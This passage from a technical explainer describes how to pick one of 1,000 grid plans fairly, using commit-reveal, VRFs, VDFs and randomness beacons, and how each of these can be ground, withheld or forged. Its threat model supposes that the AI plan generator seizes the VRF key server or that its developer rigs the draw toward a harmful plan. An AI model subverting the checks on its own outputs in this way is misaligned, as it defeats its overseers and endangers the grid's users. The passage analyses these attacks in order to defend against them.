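An extra 0.68% of slots sounds harmless, and eth2book.info considers the bias insignificant for Ethereum's own purposes. It warns that a large lottery using the same value could have a bigger problem. A lottery player cares about one rare result, and each slot in the tail roughly doubles the chance of getting it. A staker with a share α has a tail of exactly t slots with probability (1 − α)α^t. On average, the staker can therefore multiply the chance of a rare result by about

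(1 − α)(1 + 2α + 4α² + …) = (1 − α)/(1 − 2α).

This is 1.33 for a staker with 20% of the stake and 1.75 for one with 30%. If the grid operator took its seed from RANDAO, a 20% staker could raise the harmful plan's chance from 0.1% to about 0.13%. The formula grows without limit as α approaches one half, which fits eth2book.info's finding that a staker with more than about half the stake could keep lengthening the tail until they completely controlled the RANDAO value.

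The average assumes that nobody picks the epoch to suit the staker. Lido held exactly the last four slots in 737 epochs during the two years, which would have given it 16 possible results each time. Proposers are known publicly one to two epochs in advance, so an operator who could choose the epoch ten minutes beforehand could pick one in which a friendly staker held a long run of slots at the end. Announcing the epoch days ahead prevents this, but it gives large stakers time to collude. Tapolcai, Ladóczki and Nagy (2025) warn in *Slot a la carte* that staking companies might join forces temporarily when they foresee a valuable slot.

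### Computing power and luck on Cardano

The Cardano blockchain also lets each block's maker add only one valid value, so its analysis of grinding is also about withholding. An attacker needs only about $56 of computing power to choose among a million values.

However, that choice requires the attacker to control the last 20 opportunities to add a block. Someone with 20% of the stake gets all 20 with probability 0.2^20, or about 1 in 10^14, and Cardano draws a new value only once every five days. Forking can improve the attacker's odds, so that figure alone doesn't prove Cardano safe. The proof by Gaži and colleagues is stronger evidence, but it covers only attackers with up to about 12% of the stake.

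### Cancelling a draw in a smart contract

A smart contract is a program that runs on a blockchain. If any step of a transaction fails, Ethereum undoes everything except the processing fee. This protects people from half-finished payments, but it also lets them cancel a random draw after seeing the result.

In May 2021 Larva Labs released 20,000 digital characters called Meebits, some of them much rarer than others. The company's contract picked a character at random and handed it over in the same transaction, and people had already worked out which characters' numbers were rare. One attacker wrote a second contract that requested a Meebit, checked its number and cancelled the transaction unless the number was a rare one. Each cancellation returned the unwanted character and allowed another try. The attacker eventually got a rare Meebit and sold it for 200 ether, then worth about $700,000.

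If 20 of the 20,000 characters are rare enough to be worth keeping, a buyer who cancels every other purchase needs 1,000 tries on average to get one. No reveal is missing and nobody loses a deposit, so the only deterrent is the processing fee. A safer contract would take the payment in one transaction and draw the character in a later one, using a random value that didn't exist when the buyer paid. Buyers could then no longer cancel the purchase after seeing the character.

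The grid operator could make the same mistake without a blockchain. If its software picks a plan and records the draw in a single database transaction, a crash before the transaction commits erases both. The software should send outsiders a record that the draw has begun before it computes the result.

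## Verifiable random functions and what the key holder can still do

Commit-reveal needs several participants, but with a verifiable random function (VRF), one party can produce random values that everyone else can check. That party can't choose the values, but it sees them before anyone else and can refuse to publish them.

*Verifiable Random Functions* (Micali, Rabin and Vadhan, 1999) introduced the idea to fix a weakness of secret functions. Suppose the grid operator makes each day's seed by hashing a secret value with the date. Outsiders can't predict the seeds, but they can't check them either, so the operator can announce any seed it likes. If it reveals the secret to prove that today's seed is correct, everyone can compute tomorrow's.

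A VRF has a secret key and a matching public key. For any input, the holder of the secret key can compute an output and a proof, with three properties:

- Anyone who has the public key can use the proof to check the output.
- Only one output per input can pass the check, even if the key holder deliberately chose a faulty public key.
- The output looks random to anyone who has neither the secret key nor the proof, even if they have seen outputs and proofs for other inputs.

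The public key therefore works as a commitment to every output the key will ever give.

### Why an ordinary signature is not enough

A digital signature also ties a value to a key and a message, so the operator might sign the date and hash the signature to get a seed. But most signature schemes allow many valid signatures on the same message. In ECDSA, a widely used scheme, the signer picks a new random number each time, which produces a different signature. An operator who signs the same date 6,905 times has a 99.9% chance of finding a signature whose hash selects a particular plan out of 1,000.

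Some software calculates the random number from the key and the message, so an honest signer always gets the same signature. Micali and colleagues explain that this isn't enough because the verifier can't tell whether the signer followed that rule. The verification procedure itself has to reject all but one signature for each message. The signatures in Ethereum's RANDAO meet this condition.

### The elliptic-curve VRF

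*RFC 9381* (Goldberg, Reyzin and colleagues) specifies VRFs for use on the internet. Its main construction uses an elliptic curve, a set of points that can be added together. Multiplying a point by a whole number x means adding it to itself x times. The result is quick to compute even for a 256-bit x, but nobody knows a practical way to work out x from the original point and the result.

Everyone uses the same base point B. The secret key is a number x, and the public key is the point Y = xB. For an input such as a date, the key holder:

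1. hashes the input to a point H on the curve;
2. computes Γ = xH;
3. picks a one-time secret number k and computes c = Hash(Y, H, Γ, kB, kH) and s = k + cx;
4. publishes Γ, c and s as the proof, and hashes Γ to get the output.

The calculation of s keeps only the remainder after division by a fixed prime, and some curves require multiplying Γ by a small constant before hashing it. The proof takes 80 bytes on a common curve.

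The verifier works out H from the input, computes sB − cY and sH − cΓ, and puts these in place of kB and kH in the hash. If the result is c, the proof is valid, and the verifier hashes Γ to get the output. For an example with tiny numbers, let x = 7, k = 20 and c = 3, so s = 20 + 3 × 7 = 41. Then sB − cY is 41B − 21B = 20B, which equals kB, and sH − cΓ is 41H − 21H = 20H, which equals kH. The verifier sees these only as points and can't work out the 7 or the 20.

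If the key holder prefers the output from a false Γ of 9H, the verifier would compute 41H − 27H = 14H, so the key holder could put 14H into the hash instead of 20H. But this works only if c is 3, and c is a hash of all these points, including the false Γ. The real c has 128 bits, so each attempt has about a 1 in 2^128 chance of working.

A small programming error can remove this protection. Schorn (2023), in *Rigging the Vote*, describes software that left Γ out of the hash. A dishonest key holder can then fix 20B and 14H, learn that c is 3, and work out that 9H is the Γ that fits. Each new pair of starting points gives another valid output, so the key holder can grind again. Honest use would not reveal the error, because every honest proof still passes. Verifiers can protect themselves by running independently written software and testing it on the published examples in RFC 9381, which would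 expose the error because leaving out Γ changes the proofs.

The number k also has to stay secret. Anyone who learns it can calculate x = (s − k)/c, which is (41 − 20)/3 = 7 in the example, and then predict future outputs. Goldberg and colleagues therefore derive k from the secret key and the input.

The specification also defines a VRF based on RSA, an older public-key system, but it guarantees a single output for each input only if the key holder generated the key honestly. The elliptic-curve version guarantees this even if the key holder didn't, as long as verifiers take the curve and B from the specification instead of from the key holder. It is therefore the better choice for a draw in which the key holder may want to cheat.

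### Five powers the proof does not remove

The output is unpredictable only to people who don't have the key. If the input is a date, the key holder can compute the next ten years of winning positions on the day they create the key. To prevent this, the input should include a public value that doesn't exist until the candidate set is closed. This works only if the key holder can't predict that value or get it early from whoever produces it.

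A key holder who can pick a key after seeing the input can generate 6,905 keys and register the one that gives the result they like best. The procedure therefore needs a dated public register of keys that closes before the input exists. It must also limit each holder to one key, as NoCherry's planned deployment would. A few malformed keys would make the output predictable to everyone, but RFC 9381 includes a test that rejects them. With that test, the output for an unpredictable input looks random no matter how the holder made the key.

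Influence over the input is just as useful. Suppose the input is the commitment to the list of plans, and the key holder also makes that commitment. They can try different salts, compute the output for each in private, and publish the commitment that gives them the plan they want, along with a valid proof.

One remedy is to have someone other than the key holder choose the input. Siddiqui, Nowakowski and colleagues (2026), in *Themis Consensus Extension*, describe a blockchain in which one participant chooses the transactions for a block and the next participant's key determines their order. They assume that the two don't collude, and acknowledge that one participant may sometimes hold both positions. If the blockchain picks participants independently in proportion to stake, someone with 20% of the stake would hold both in 4% of cases.

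The key holder can also compute the output, dislike it and refuse to publish it, which is the last-revealer attack with a single participant. Having only one valid output doesn't prevent this, so Siddiqui and colleagues treat refusal as an offence that the blockchain has to punish. As with commit-reveal deposits, the penalty has to exceed the possible gain. Alternatively, several people can share the key through a threshold signature, so that no single holder can block the result. Hanke, Movahedi and Williams (2018) proposed this in *DFINITY Technology Overview Series Consensus System*. It assumes that the number of holders who collude is too small to compute the output early, and that enough holders stay online to produce it.

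Finally, the key holder can tell the generator the output in advance. The proof is the same whether they did or not, so nobody can detect a leak from the proof. If the candidate set is closed first, the generator can't use the leaked output to change that day's list. If the key itself leaks, the generator can compute every later output as soon as its input is known, so the key should be on a machine that the generator can't reach. Both measures depend on people enforcing them.

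### How Algorand chooses a leader

The Algorand blockchain uses VRFs to choose who proposes each block. In the original design, every participant applies their secret key to a public seed and gets a random number, called a credential, for each coin they own. The holder of the lowest credential proposes the block. Nobody else knows who won until the winner announces it, so an attacker can't disable the winner's computer beforehand.

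If participants could choose keys after seeing the seed, someone with 1% of the coins would have a 1% chance of winning with each new key. After trying 459 keys, they would have a 99% chance of having found a winning one, and they could repeat this every round. To take part, an account must therefore put its public VRF key in a registration transaction, as Algorand's *Key Registration Transaction* specifies.

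The key must also be registered well before the seed appears. Under the rules in Algorand's *Seed*, the draw for round r uses the seed from round r − 2 but the keys and balances from round r − 320, so a participant must register a key at least 318 rounds before the seed appears. Up to 159 proposers contribute to the seed in the meantime, and if at least one of them is honest, the participant can't predict the seed when registering the key.

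Each proposer computes a new seed by applying their VRF key to the seed from two rounds earlier and hashing the output with their address. In two of every 160 rounds, the input to this hash also includes the hash of an older block. If the first attempt to agree on a block fails, new proposals for that round leave out the proposer's VRF output and hash the earlier seed instead. Algorand's *Seed Calculation* explains that this keeps malicious proposers from manipulating the seed through retries.

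A participant can still withhold a credential. In the original design, the winning credential became the next seed, so someone who held the three lowest credentials could choose among three seeds by choosing which credential to announce. *Computing Optimal Manipulations in Cryptographic Self-Selection Proof-of-Stake Protocols* (Ferreira, Ganesh and colleagues, 2024) calculates how much a participant can gain this way. It lowered the known limit on the share of rounds that someone with 10% of the coins can win from 21.12% to 10.15%, the figure Alpturer and Weinberg cite.

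The gain depends heavily on whether a participant sees the other credentials before announcing their own. Someone with 20% of the coins can lead at most 20.21% of rounds if they must announce before seeing any honest credentials, but at least 20.68% if they see all of them first. The gain above 20% is more than three times as large in the second case. Algorand has since changed how it updates the seed, so these figures apply to the original design.

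Withholding also leaves a statistical trace. *Profitable Manipulations of Cryptographic Self-Selection are Statistically Detectable* (2024) shows that profitable cheating makes the winning credentials larger than normal in some rounds and smaller in others. But as on Ethereum, such tests would miss someone who cheats only once.

### Why a lottery should not use the block seed

In its developer documentation, Algorand warns against using the block seed directly in a lottery. A participant who sees that the new seed would make them lose the lottery can decline to propose the block, as a RANDAO proposer can.

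The documentation describes a separate service that applies its own VRF key to the seed of every eighth block. A smart contract checks the proof and stores the output. A block proposer without the service's key can't tell which block seed would win the lottery, and the service can't choose the block seed.

But the service can compute the output as soon as the seed appears, so the lottery has to close well before then. In the documentation's example, people can buy tickets until round 3000, and the contract uses the random value from round 3162. An operator of the service who colludes with a proposer can tell them whether the proposed block would win, and the proposer can then decide whether to publish it. This gives them one bit of influence for each block they can withhold. Even without colluding, the operator can refuse to publish the output.

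### Chainlink's rules for its customers

Chainlink, an oracle service that supplies blockchains with outside data, sells VRF outputs to smart contracts. A contract requests a random value, and Chainlink returns one in a later transaction along with a proof, which the contract's software checks. According to Dedaub's *Chainlink VRF V2 Audit*, an attack would require both the oracle's secret key and control of the other source of randomness.

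Customers can undo this protection by misusing the values. Chainlink's *VRF Security Considerations* says any repeated or cancelled request is an incorrect use of the service, because it could let someone discard an unfavourable result. A contract must also stop accepting bets or other inputs before it makes a request.

Another rule is that customers should make Chainlink wait until enough blocks follow a request that rewriting them would cost more than the draw is worth. The people who add blocks could otherwise rewrite recent history and move the request to a different block, which would change the output. They couldn't predict the new value, but they would get another draw. The rule assumes that customers can estimate how much an attacker stands to gain.

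These rules don't stop Chainlink's own nodes from withholding a response. Chainlink acknowledged this when it introduced the service, and said it planned to fine nodes that did so and possibly exclude them from later paid requests.

### When the AI developer holds the key

Suppose the company that developed the generator also holds the VRF key for the daily draw among its 1,000 plans, two of which are harmful. The company might want a harmful plan to win, or the generator might have gained control of the server that stores the key. The company registered the key long ago and can't replace it. The danger then depends on the VRF's input and on what happens if no output appears:

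| VRF input | How the key holder can cheat | Chance of a harmful plan |
|---|---|---|
| The date | Put a harmful plan in the winning position | 100% |
| The company's commitment to the list | Try salts until a harmful plan wins | Almost 100% |
| The commitment and a later public value, with one redraw allowed | Withhold the output once | 0.4% |
| The commitment and a later public value, with no redraw | Withhold the output, but get no second draw | At most 0.2% |

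If a burnt-out transformer costs £10 million, allowing one redraw raises the expected cost from £20,000 to just under £40,000. To avoid redraws, the grid operator could prepare a conservative plan and use it whenever the output is late. The company could still veto any plan that would cost it money by missing the deadline, so it should pay a penalty when it does.

The fairness of this design depends mostly on the later public value. If nobody can influence or predict that value, the operator can get a fair seed by hashing it with the commitment, as NoCherry does. Adding the company's VRF then makes the draw worse, because the company can block the draw by withholding its VRF output.

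The VRF is useful if someone might be able to influence the public value. For example, without the company's key, a block proposer who can choose between two values can't tell which one selects a harmful plan. But if the proposer and the company collude, the company can compute both results and tell the proposer which value to publish. The grid's regulator would therefore be a safer key holder, since it has less to gain from any particular plan and can keep the key away from the company's servers.

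## Verifiable delay functions

A VRF key holder and the last participant in a commit-reveal protocol can both see the result while they can still block it. A delay function prevents this by making the result slow to compute. Suppose several organisations each publish a random number before noon, and turning these numbers into a seed takes two hours. Someone submitting the last number at 11:59 can't find out before the deadline which number would select the plan they want, or whether they would do better to submit nothing.

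A verifiable delay function (VDF) is slow to compute, but everyone else can check the result quickly. Boneh's *Verifiable delay functions* describes the goal as slowing things down in a verifiable way.

### How long the delay has to be

Let W be the time from when an attacker could first know everyone else's numbers until the deadline for the attacker's own. Let D be the time an honest computer needs to calculate the result, and suppose the attacker's computer is δ times as fast. The attacker needs D/δ, so nobody can choose or withhold a number with the result in view as long as

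D/δ > W, or equivalently D > δW.

If the organisations accept numbers from 11:50 to noon, and an attacker might be ten times as fast, the delay has to exceed 100 minutes. With a two-hour delay, the attacker couldn't finish before 12:02. More computers wouldn't help. A thousand of them could test a thousand possible numbers at once, but none would finish before noon.

The attacker may still learn the result long before everyone else. If the last number arrives at noon, the attacker knows the seed at 12:12 and the public learns it at 2 p.m. Raikwar and Gligoroski list this head start for the fastest processors as a drawback of delay-based designs. The candidate set therefore has to close by noon too, or the generator could use those 108 minutes to put a harmful plan in the winning position.

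### Hash chains, Sloth and Unicorn

The simplest delay function hashes a value, hashes the result, and repeats this billions of times. Each hash takes the previous one as its input, so extra processors don't speed up the computation. At ten million hashes a second, an hour's delay takes 36 billion hashes.

Checking the result requires repeating every step, which takes an hour on a single processor, but checkers can split the work. If the operator publishes 1,000 evenly spaced values from the chain, 1,000 processors can each check one stretch at the same time and finish in 3.6 seconds.

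In 2015, Arjen Lenstra and Benjamin Wesolowski proposed Sloth, a delay function that is faster to check than to compute because it uses square roots modulo a prime. For example, modulo 23 (keeping only the remainder after division by 23), a square root of 2 is 2⁶, or 18. Squaring 18 gives 324, which leaves a remainder of 2 and so confirms the root. With a 2,048-bit prime, finding a root takes about 2,000 multiplications in sequence, while checking it takes one. Sloth computes a long chain of roots and slightly changes the number after each one, so that nobody can merge the steps into one. In principle, an hour's computation takes about two seconds to check, but the checking time grows with the delay, so a day's computation takes about 43 seconds.

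Lenstra and Wesolowski used Sloth in a protocol called Unicorn, which works like the noon example. Participants publish their numbers openly, and the protocol hashes them together and runs the hash through Sloth. Nobody makes a commitment, so there is no reveal to withhold. If the delay is long enough, one honest participant makes the result unpredictable even if all the others conspire. Cleve's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it assumes a party can compute what the result would be at any point in the protocol, and Unicorn's delay leaves no time for that.

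### Repeated squaring and Wesolowski's proof

Dan Boneh and colleagues formally defined verifiable delay functions (VDFs) in 2018. According to Mondal, Rooparaghunath and Gupta (2023), in *Poster*, a VDF takes a set number of steps to compute, which parallel processors can't speed up much, has only one valid output per input, and comes with a proof whose checking time hardly depends on the delay. A hash chain has the first two properties but lacks the third.

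The best-known construction starts with a number x and squares it T times, keeping only the remainder modulo a large number N each time. The result is

y = x^(2^T) mod N.

With N = 77, x = 2 and T = 4, the four squarings give 4, 16, 25 (256 minus 231) and 9 (625 minus 616), so y = 9.

Wesolowski (2018), in *Efficient verifiable delay functions*, found a short proof that y is correct. It has three steps:

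1. A hash of x and y determines a prime ℓ, the challenge. Suppose it is 5.
2. Whoever computed y divides 2^T by ℓ to get a quotient q and a remainder r, and publishes π = x^q mod N. Here 16 = 3 × 5 + 1, so q = 3, r = 1 and π = 2³ = 8.
3. The verifier works out r and checks that π^ℓ · x^r mod N equals y. Here 8⁵ leaves a remainder of 43 modulo 77, and 43 × 2 = 86, which leaves 9.

The check works because π^ℓ · x^r equals x^(qℓ + r), and qℓ + r equals 2^T. In practice, N has 2,048 bits or more, T can be in the billions, and ℓ has at least 128 bits. The verifier can find r without writing out 2^T, so the whole check takes only hundreds of multiplications.

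The challenge has to depend on y. If everyone knew in advance that ℓ would be 5, a cheater could pick π = 3 first, compute 3⁵ × 2 mod 77 = 24, and announce 24 as the output. When ℓ comes from a hash, changing y changes ℓ, and the cheater would have to find an ℓ-th root modulo N. Nobody knows a practical way to do this for a large N without knowing its factors.

One false output can be proved without such a root. Changing the sign of both y and π leaves the equation true because ℓ is odd. In the example, −9 and −8 are equivalent to 68 and 69 modulo 77, so an output of 68 with the proof 69 also passes if the challenge is again 5. Whoever publishes the result could then choose between two seeds, giving them one bit of influence. Software can prevent this by always using the smaller of y and N − y.

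### Recovering a withheld value

Unicorn needs the full delay for every draw. In 2023, Choi and colleagues introduced Bicorn, a family of protocols that need it only when someone fails to reveal. Everyone starts with a number g and the result of squaring it T times, h = g^(2^T) mod N, which someone has computed in advance. Each participant picks a secret number a and publishes c = g^a mod N as a commitment.

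If the participant later reveals a, anyone can quickly compute h^a mod N. If not, anyone can get the same number by starting with c and squaring T times modulo N, because both methods compute g^(a × 2^T) mod N. For example, if N = 77, g = 2 and T = 4, then h = 2^16 mod 77 = 9. A participant who chooses a = 3 publishes c = 2³ = 8. If the participant reveals a, anyone can compute 9³ mod 77 = 36. Otherwise, squaring 8 four times modulo 77 gives 64, 15, 71 and 36.

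The protocol combines these numbers from all the participants into the seed. The real versions also stop a late participant from choosing a c that cancels out someone else's. A participant then can't change the result by refusing to reveal, provided the delay is too long for anyone to compute the result before the commitments close.

A participant who refuses to reveal still gains time. Mondal and colleagues point out that the last participant can compute the result immediately from everyone else's reveals, while the others have to wait out the delay. In the grid example, that participant could spend an hour or two trading electricity while knowing which plan will run tomorrow.

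Their own protocol, RandGener, gives each participant a separate N and lets only that participant know its factors. A participant who knows the factors can compute their contribution quickly, and if it never arrives, the others can compute it slowly. RandGener penalises participants who withhold and rewards those who do the work. Each worker's name is built into the proof so that nobody else can claim the reward.

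### Whoever knows the factors of N

Anyone who knows the factors of N can skip the delay. For N = 77 = 7 × 11, the product of 7 − 1 and 11 − 1 is 60. As long as x shares no factor with 77, only the exponent's remainder modulo 60 matters. For a delay of a million squarings, the exponent is 2^1,000,000, which leaves a remainder of 16 when divided by 60. With x = 2, the answer is therefore 2^16 mod 77, which is 9 again. This takes a few dozen multiplications instead of a million.

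Anyone who knows the factors can also find ℓ-th roots, and therefore forge a valid proof for any output. If the grid operator generated N and kept the factors, it could announce any seed it liked.

Several organisations can generate N together without any one of them learning its factors. The other solution is to use a class group, whose elements can take the place of numbers modulo N. A single public number, the discriminant, defines the group. The shortcut would require knowing how many elements the group has, and nobody knows a practical way to count them for a large discriminant. Anyone can therefore pick a discriminant from public random data without creating a secret. Cryptographers have studied this counting problem less than factoring, and a large quantum computer could solve both.

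An attacker can also try to factor N. The public record for RSA challenge numbers, which are products of two large primes, had stood at 829 bits since 2020. *New RSA number factored* reports that Eric Lu announced the factors of an 862-bit number on 3 September 2026. The work took about 4,900 days of graphics processor time, or $400,000 at market prices, according to a passage quoted on Hacker News that appears to come from Lu's own account. Sixteen days later, *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gave the factors of an 896-bit number, which were found with Anthropic's AI model Claude. Anyone can now use those factors to skip the delay in a VDF that uses that number as N.

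The work needed by the best known factoring method grows roughly in proportion to

exp(1.923 (ln N)^(1/3) (ln ln N)^(2/3)).

By this formula, a 1,024-bit number takes nearly 80 times as much work to factor as an 862-bit one, or about $30 million at Lu's prices. That figure may already be too high, since *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that AI agents have found a cheaper way to factor such keys. A 2,048-bit number is much safer. *Is RSA broken?* estimates that it is about 35 billion times as hard to factor as the 896-bit one, and attributes the September records to better engineering, not new mathematics. A much faster factoring method would invalidate this estimate.

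A VDF's modulus N should be comfortably large enough to resist factoring for as long as it is in use, which may be years. Someone who secretly factors it can produce correct outputs early, and nobody would notice. Factoring N later doesn't affect draws that are already over, since their seeds only had to stay unknown for a few hours. A larger modulus adds little computation, because each squaring takes longer and a two-hour delay therefore needs fewer of them. For a new system, 3,072 bits would be a sensible choice.

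### Faster machines and faster mathematics

Nobody can measure δ directly, because an attacker may have built a special chip in secret. Designers can reduce the danger by running the honest computation on the fastest hardware available and assuming an attacker's hardware is several times faster. But if someone finds a way to do the steps in parallel, that margin may disappear.

Researchers designed the VDF MinRoot with Ethereum in mind. It computes a long chain of fifth roots modulo a prime of about 256 bits. Computing each root takes more than 200 sequential multiplications, and checking it takes three. Biryukov, Fisch and colleagues showed in *Cryptanalysis of Algebraic Verifiable Delay Functions* (2024) that parallel processors can find such roots in fewer sequential steps than the designers assumed.

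The attack uses the fact that the root of a product is the product of the roots. In the Sloth example modulo 23, the same calculation gives 18 as a root of 2 and 16 as a root of 3. Multiplying them gives 288, which leaves a remainder of 12, and 12 is a root of 6. An attacker with a table of roots of small primes can therefore replace a long calculation with a few multiplications. Most large numbers don't split into small primes, so the attacker multiplies the number by many others whose roots are known and uses a huge number of processors to search for a product that does split.

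For 256-bit numbers, such products are common enough to make the search conceivable, though the processors would have to exchange data extremely fast. For 2,048-bit numbers, they are far too rare. The attack may never be practical, but it disproved the assumption behind MinRoot's security. It also applies to Sloth++, a successor to Sloth.

### Putting a price on an attack

*Economic Security of VDF-Based Randomness Beacons* asks when renting faster hardware would be profitable. If the hardware costs c per second, one computation costs the attacker cD/δ. An attacker who expects to gain V on average from finishing before everyone else makes no profit if

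D ≥ (δ/c) V.

If an attacker has a threefold speed advantage and pays $0.05 per second, the delay must increase by one minute for every dollar the attacker could gain. A gain of $100 therefore requires 100 minutes. For a hypothetical VDF on Ethereum, assuming a 2.5-fold advantage and rental at $0.00046 per second, an average gain of $50 requires a delay of 3.1 days, and $10,000 requires 629 days. If several applications use the same random value, the designer must add up the gains from all of them.

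These thresholds are much too pessimistic for a draw whose inputs and candidates are already final. The model counts any early finish as a success and leaves out the contribution window W. An attacker who finishes at 12:12 has missed the noon deadline and can no longer bias the seed, however much they spent on computation. The thresholds do apply where early knowledge is valuable in itself, as in financial markets. For a harmful grid plan worth $10 million to an attacker, the first set of figures would require a delay of 19 years, whereas the condition D > δW requires 100 minutes.

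The model's grinding example also contradicts its conclusion that trying more seeds calls for longer delays. Under its assumptions about rewards and costs, the required delay is ten minutes for one seed but about 2.3 minutes for 1,024, because the cost grows faster than the best reward. Since attackers can choose how many seeds to try, the designer needs the highest threshold, about 10.6 minutes, which occurs at two seeds.

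### Tezos, Ethereum and Cardano

The Tezos blockchain combines commit-reveal with a VDF. According to Tezos' *Randomness generation*, the maker of every 112th block commits to a random number and must reveal it during the first 400 blocks of a later cycle or lose some rewards. The software hashes the revealed numbers together and uses the result as the input to a VDF with 2.4 billion squarings in a class group. The group's discriminant comes from an earlier seed, so each cycle has a new group. Anyone can compute the output, and the first person to submit a correct one earns a reward.

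If a block takes six seconds, the reveals last 40 minutes, and an attacker would have to do a million squarings a second to finish in that time. Even at that speed, the attacker would finish in time only if everyone else revealed at the very start.

If nobody submits a VDF output before the cycle ends, Tezos uses the hash of the revealed numbers instead. This keeps the blockchain running, but it gives the last revealer a choice of two seeds again. To exploit that choice, an attacker would have to keep every VDF output off the blockchain for the rest of the cycle, which is difficult while anyone can submit one.

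Ethereum has no VDF. Justin Drake, a researcher at the Ethereum Foundation, proposed feeding the output of RANDAO, its commit-reveal scheme, into a VDF, but Raikwar and Gligoroski noted in 2022 that the design had no formal security analysis. After the weaknesses in MinRoot became known, the foundation decided not to use a VDF for the time being. Large stakers can therefore still gain slightly by withholding blocks. In 2025, Cardano's developers proposed Ouroboros Phalanx, a design that adds a VDF to Cardano to make grinding require more computation. The version of Cardano that Gaži and colleagues analysed doesn't have one.

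Blockchains need a quick proof because thousands of computers have to check every seed. A grid operator that makes one draw a day could instead use a two-hour hash chain, which the regulator and a few other organisations could run in full at the same time. They would get the seed as soon as the operator did, without trusting anyone's modulus or a newer branch of mathematics.

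## Public randomness beacons

Instead of making its own seeds, the grid operator can name a future value from a randomness beacon, a service that publishes fresh random values on a fixed schedule. The Bundestag used NIST's beacon this way to draw towns for its citizens' assembly, and NoCherry uses drand.

Michael Rabin proposed randomness beacons in *Transaction protection by beacons* (1983), partly to help strangers sign contracts by electronic mail. If Alice signs first, Bob can keep her signature and never send his own. No exchange of messages can rule this out without a trusted intermediary, but a beacon can make it unlikely to work. In a simple version of the scheme, a beacon broadcasts a random number from 1 to 100 every minute. Alice and Bob agree on a number, say 37, and each sends the other a signed promise to be bound by the contract if 37 comes up next. If Bob takes Alice's promise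 and sends nothing, he has a 1 in 100 chance of binding her without being bound himself, and she then stops dealing with him. If both are honest, they repeat this until their number comes up, which takes 100 broadcasts on average.

*Breeding unicorns* points out that a beacon's main purpose is to let people who don't trust each other agree on the same random number, not to supply better random numbers than a computer can make for itself. The number is public, so NIST warns users never to use its beacon's values as secret keys. NIST has published at most about seven million of these 512-bit values since 2013. A key made by hashing one of them therefore has at most 23 bits of min-entropy, and an attacker could test every possibility in about seven seconds at a million hashes a second. The salts in the grid operator's commitments also have to stay secret until the draw, so they must come from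 a private generator.

Beacons differ mainly in whom their users have to trust. Users of NIST's beacon have to trust one government agency. drand divides a key among a group of organisations, so a large part of the group would have to conspire to predict its values. CURBy, a beacon at the University of Colorado, divides the work between two laboratories and drand, and publishes a record of each step.

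### How NIST makes a pulse

NIST started a prototype in September 2013, after the cryptographer Ron Rivest suggested that public random values would help with auditing voting machines. Every 60 seconds it publishes a record called a pulse, which contains 512 fresh random bits. Kelsey, Brandão and colleagues (2019), in *A Reference for Randomness Beacons*, set out the current format. A pulse has 21 fields, and these five do most of the work:

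1. The local random value is a hash of the outputs of at least two hardware random number generators. One of NIST's generators works by detecting photons.
2. The previous output links the pulse to the one before it.
3. The advance commitment is a hash of the next pulse's local random value.
4. The signature covers all the fields before it.
5. The output is a hash of everything above, including the signature. This is the value to use in a draw.

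For example, the noon pulse reveals the local random value that NIST committed to at 11:59 and commits NIST to the value for 12:01. These commitments are for people who want to combine several beacons. If a Chilean beacon publishes at the same minutes in the same format, neither operator can choose its local value after seeing the other's.

Each pulse includes the previous pulse's output, so the pulses form a hash chain. If NIST later altered the noon pulse, its output would change and no longer match the one recorded at 12:01. NIST could sign a new series of pulses, but anyone who had saved an original pulse from later that day could show that NIST had signed two different versions of the chain.

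Each pulse also contains the outputs of the first pulses of the hour, day, month and year, so a checker can verify the link between two distant pulses without going through every minute between them. The checker goes back a year at a time, then a month, a day, an hour and finally a minute at a time. For two pulses 50 years apart, this takes fewer than 200 pulses instead of about 26 million.

NIST's beacon service is still officially unfinished. Its page, last updated in February 2025, labels it "Version 2.0 Beta" and a work in progress. The format document, NIST IR 8213, has been a draft since May 2019, and NIST's *Interoperable Randomness Beacons* still gives 2022 as the planned date for the final version. In the June 2024 talk *Pulses of Unpredictability*, Brandão was still discussing the signature scheme and how to combine beacons. An organisation that needs a guaranteed service for years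 should take the beta label seriously, though it doesn't make the values any less random.

### What a corrupt operator could do

Kelsey and colleagues list several rules that they call promises, because outsiders generally can't check whether a beacon's operator keeps them. The operator promises to use at least two independent generators, not to generate the random bits too far ahead, and not to publish a pulse before its stated time. If a pulse is more than 15 seconds late, the operator must leave a gap instead of publishing it.

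A corrupt operator could replace the hardware generators with a pseudorandom generator whose seed it knows. The operator could then compute pulses far into the future, and they would pass every statistical test, as Eddie Tipton's winning lottery numbers probably would have.

The operator could also grind, trying many values until one gives the output it wants. By 11:59 it has committed to the local random value in the noon pulse, but it can still choose the local value for 12:01. Each choice changes the commitment in the noon pulse, and therefore the signature and the output. If the operator can make 1,000 signatures a second, it needs about seven seconds to be almost certain of getting a particular plan out of 1,000. In a full minute it could try 60,000 versions of the noon pulse, all of them valid, which gives it almost 16 bits of influence.

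The format has an optional defence against computing pulses far ahead. The operator can occasionally include the hash of an outside value that nobody could have known earlier, such as a lottery result. If a result drawn at 11 p.m. enters the chain at midnight, nobody can compute the next day's noon pulse before 11 p.m. This prevents the operator from selling next year's values, but the operator still has 13 hours to run a search that takes seven seconds, so the defence does little to protect a draw from a short list.

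The operator can't change a published pulse without leaving evidence, as long as somebody saved the original. It also can't change a local random value after committing to it, although it can withhold the whole pulse and create a gap.

For the grid operator, NIST may still be a reasonable choice, since it has no obvious interest in which plan wins. But someone who does could bribe an employee or break into the machine that makes the pulses.

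### drand and its shared key

drand began in 2017 as a project of Nicolas Gailly, then a doctoral student at EPFL, a Swiss technical university. The volunteers who run its main network call themselves the League of Entropy. When the League of Entropy (2020) launched the production network, it named Cloudflare, EPFL, Kudelski Security, Protocol Labs and the University of Chile as founding members.

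The members sign each round's number with a key that none of them has ever seen. They create it by distributed key generation. For a small example, suppose there are three members and any two must be able to sign. Each member secretly chooses a straight line:

- Member 1 chooses 3 + 2x.
- Member 2 chooses 4 + 5x.
- Member 3 chooses 1 + x.

Each member privately tells member 1 the height of their line at x = 1, member 2 the height at x = 2, and member 3 the height at x = 3. Each member then adds up the numbers they hold and keeps the remainder after division by 11 as their share. Member 1 has 5 + 9 + 2 = 16, which leaves a share of 5. Members 2 and 3 get shares of 2 and 10.

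The three lines add up to 8 + 8x, so the group's private key is 8, the height at x = 0. No member knows the key, because each knows only their own line and one point on each of the others. Two shares are enough to work out the combined line, but one share reveals nothing about the key. The members also publish points on an elliptic curve that let everyone work out the public key, 8G, without learning the 8. A larger group with threshold t replaces the lines with curves that t points determine.

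### How a round becomes a random value

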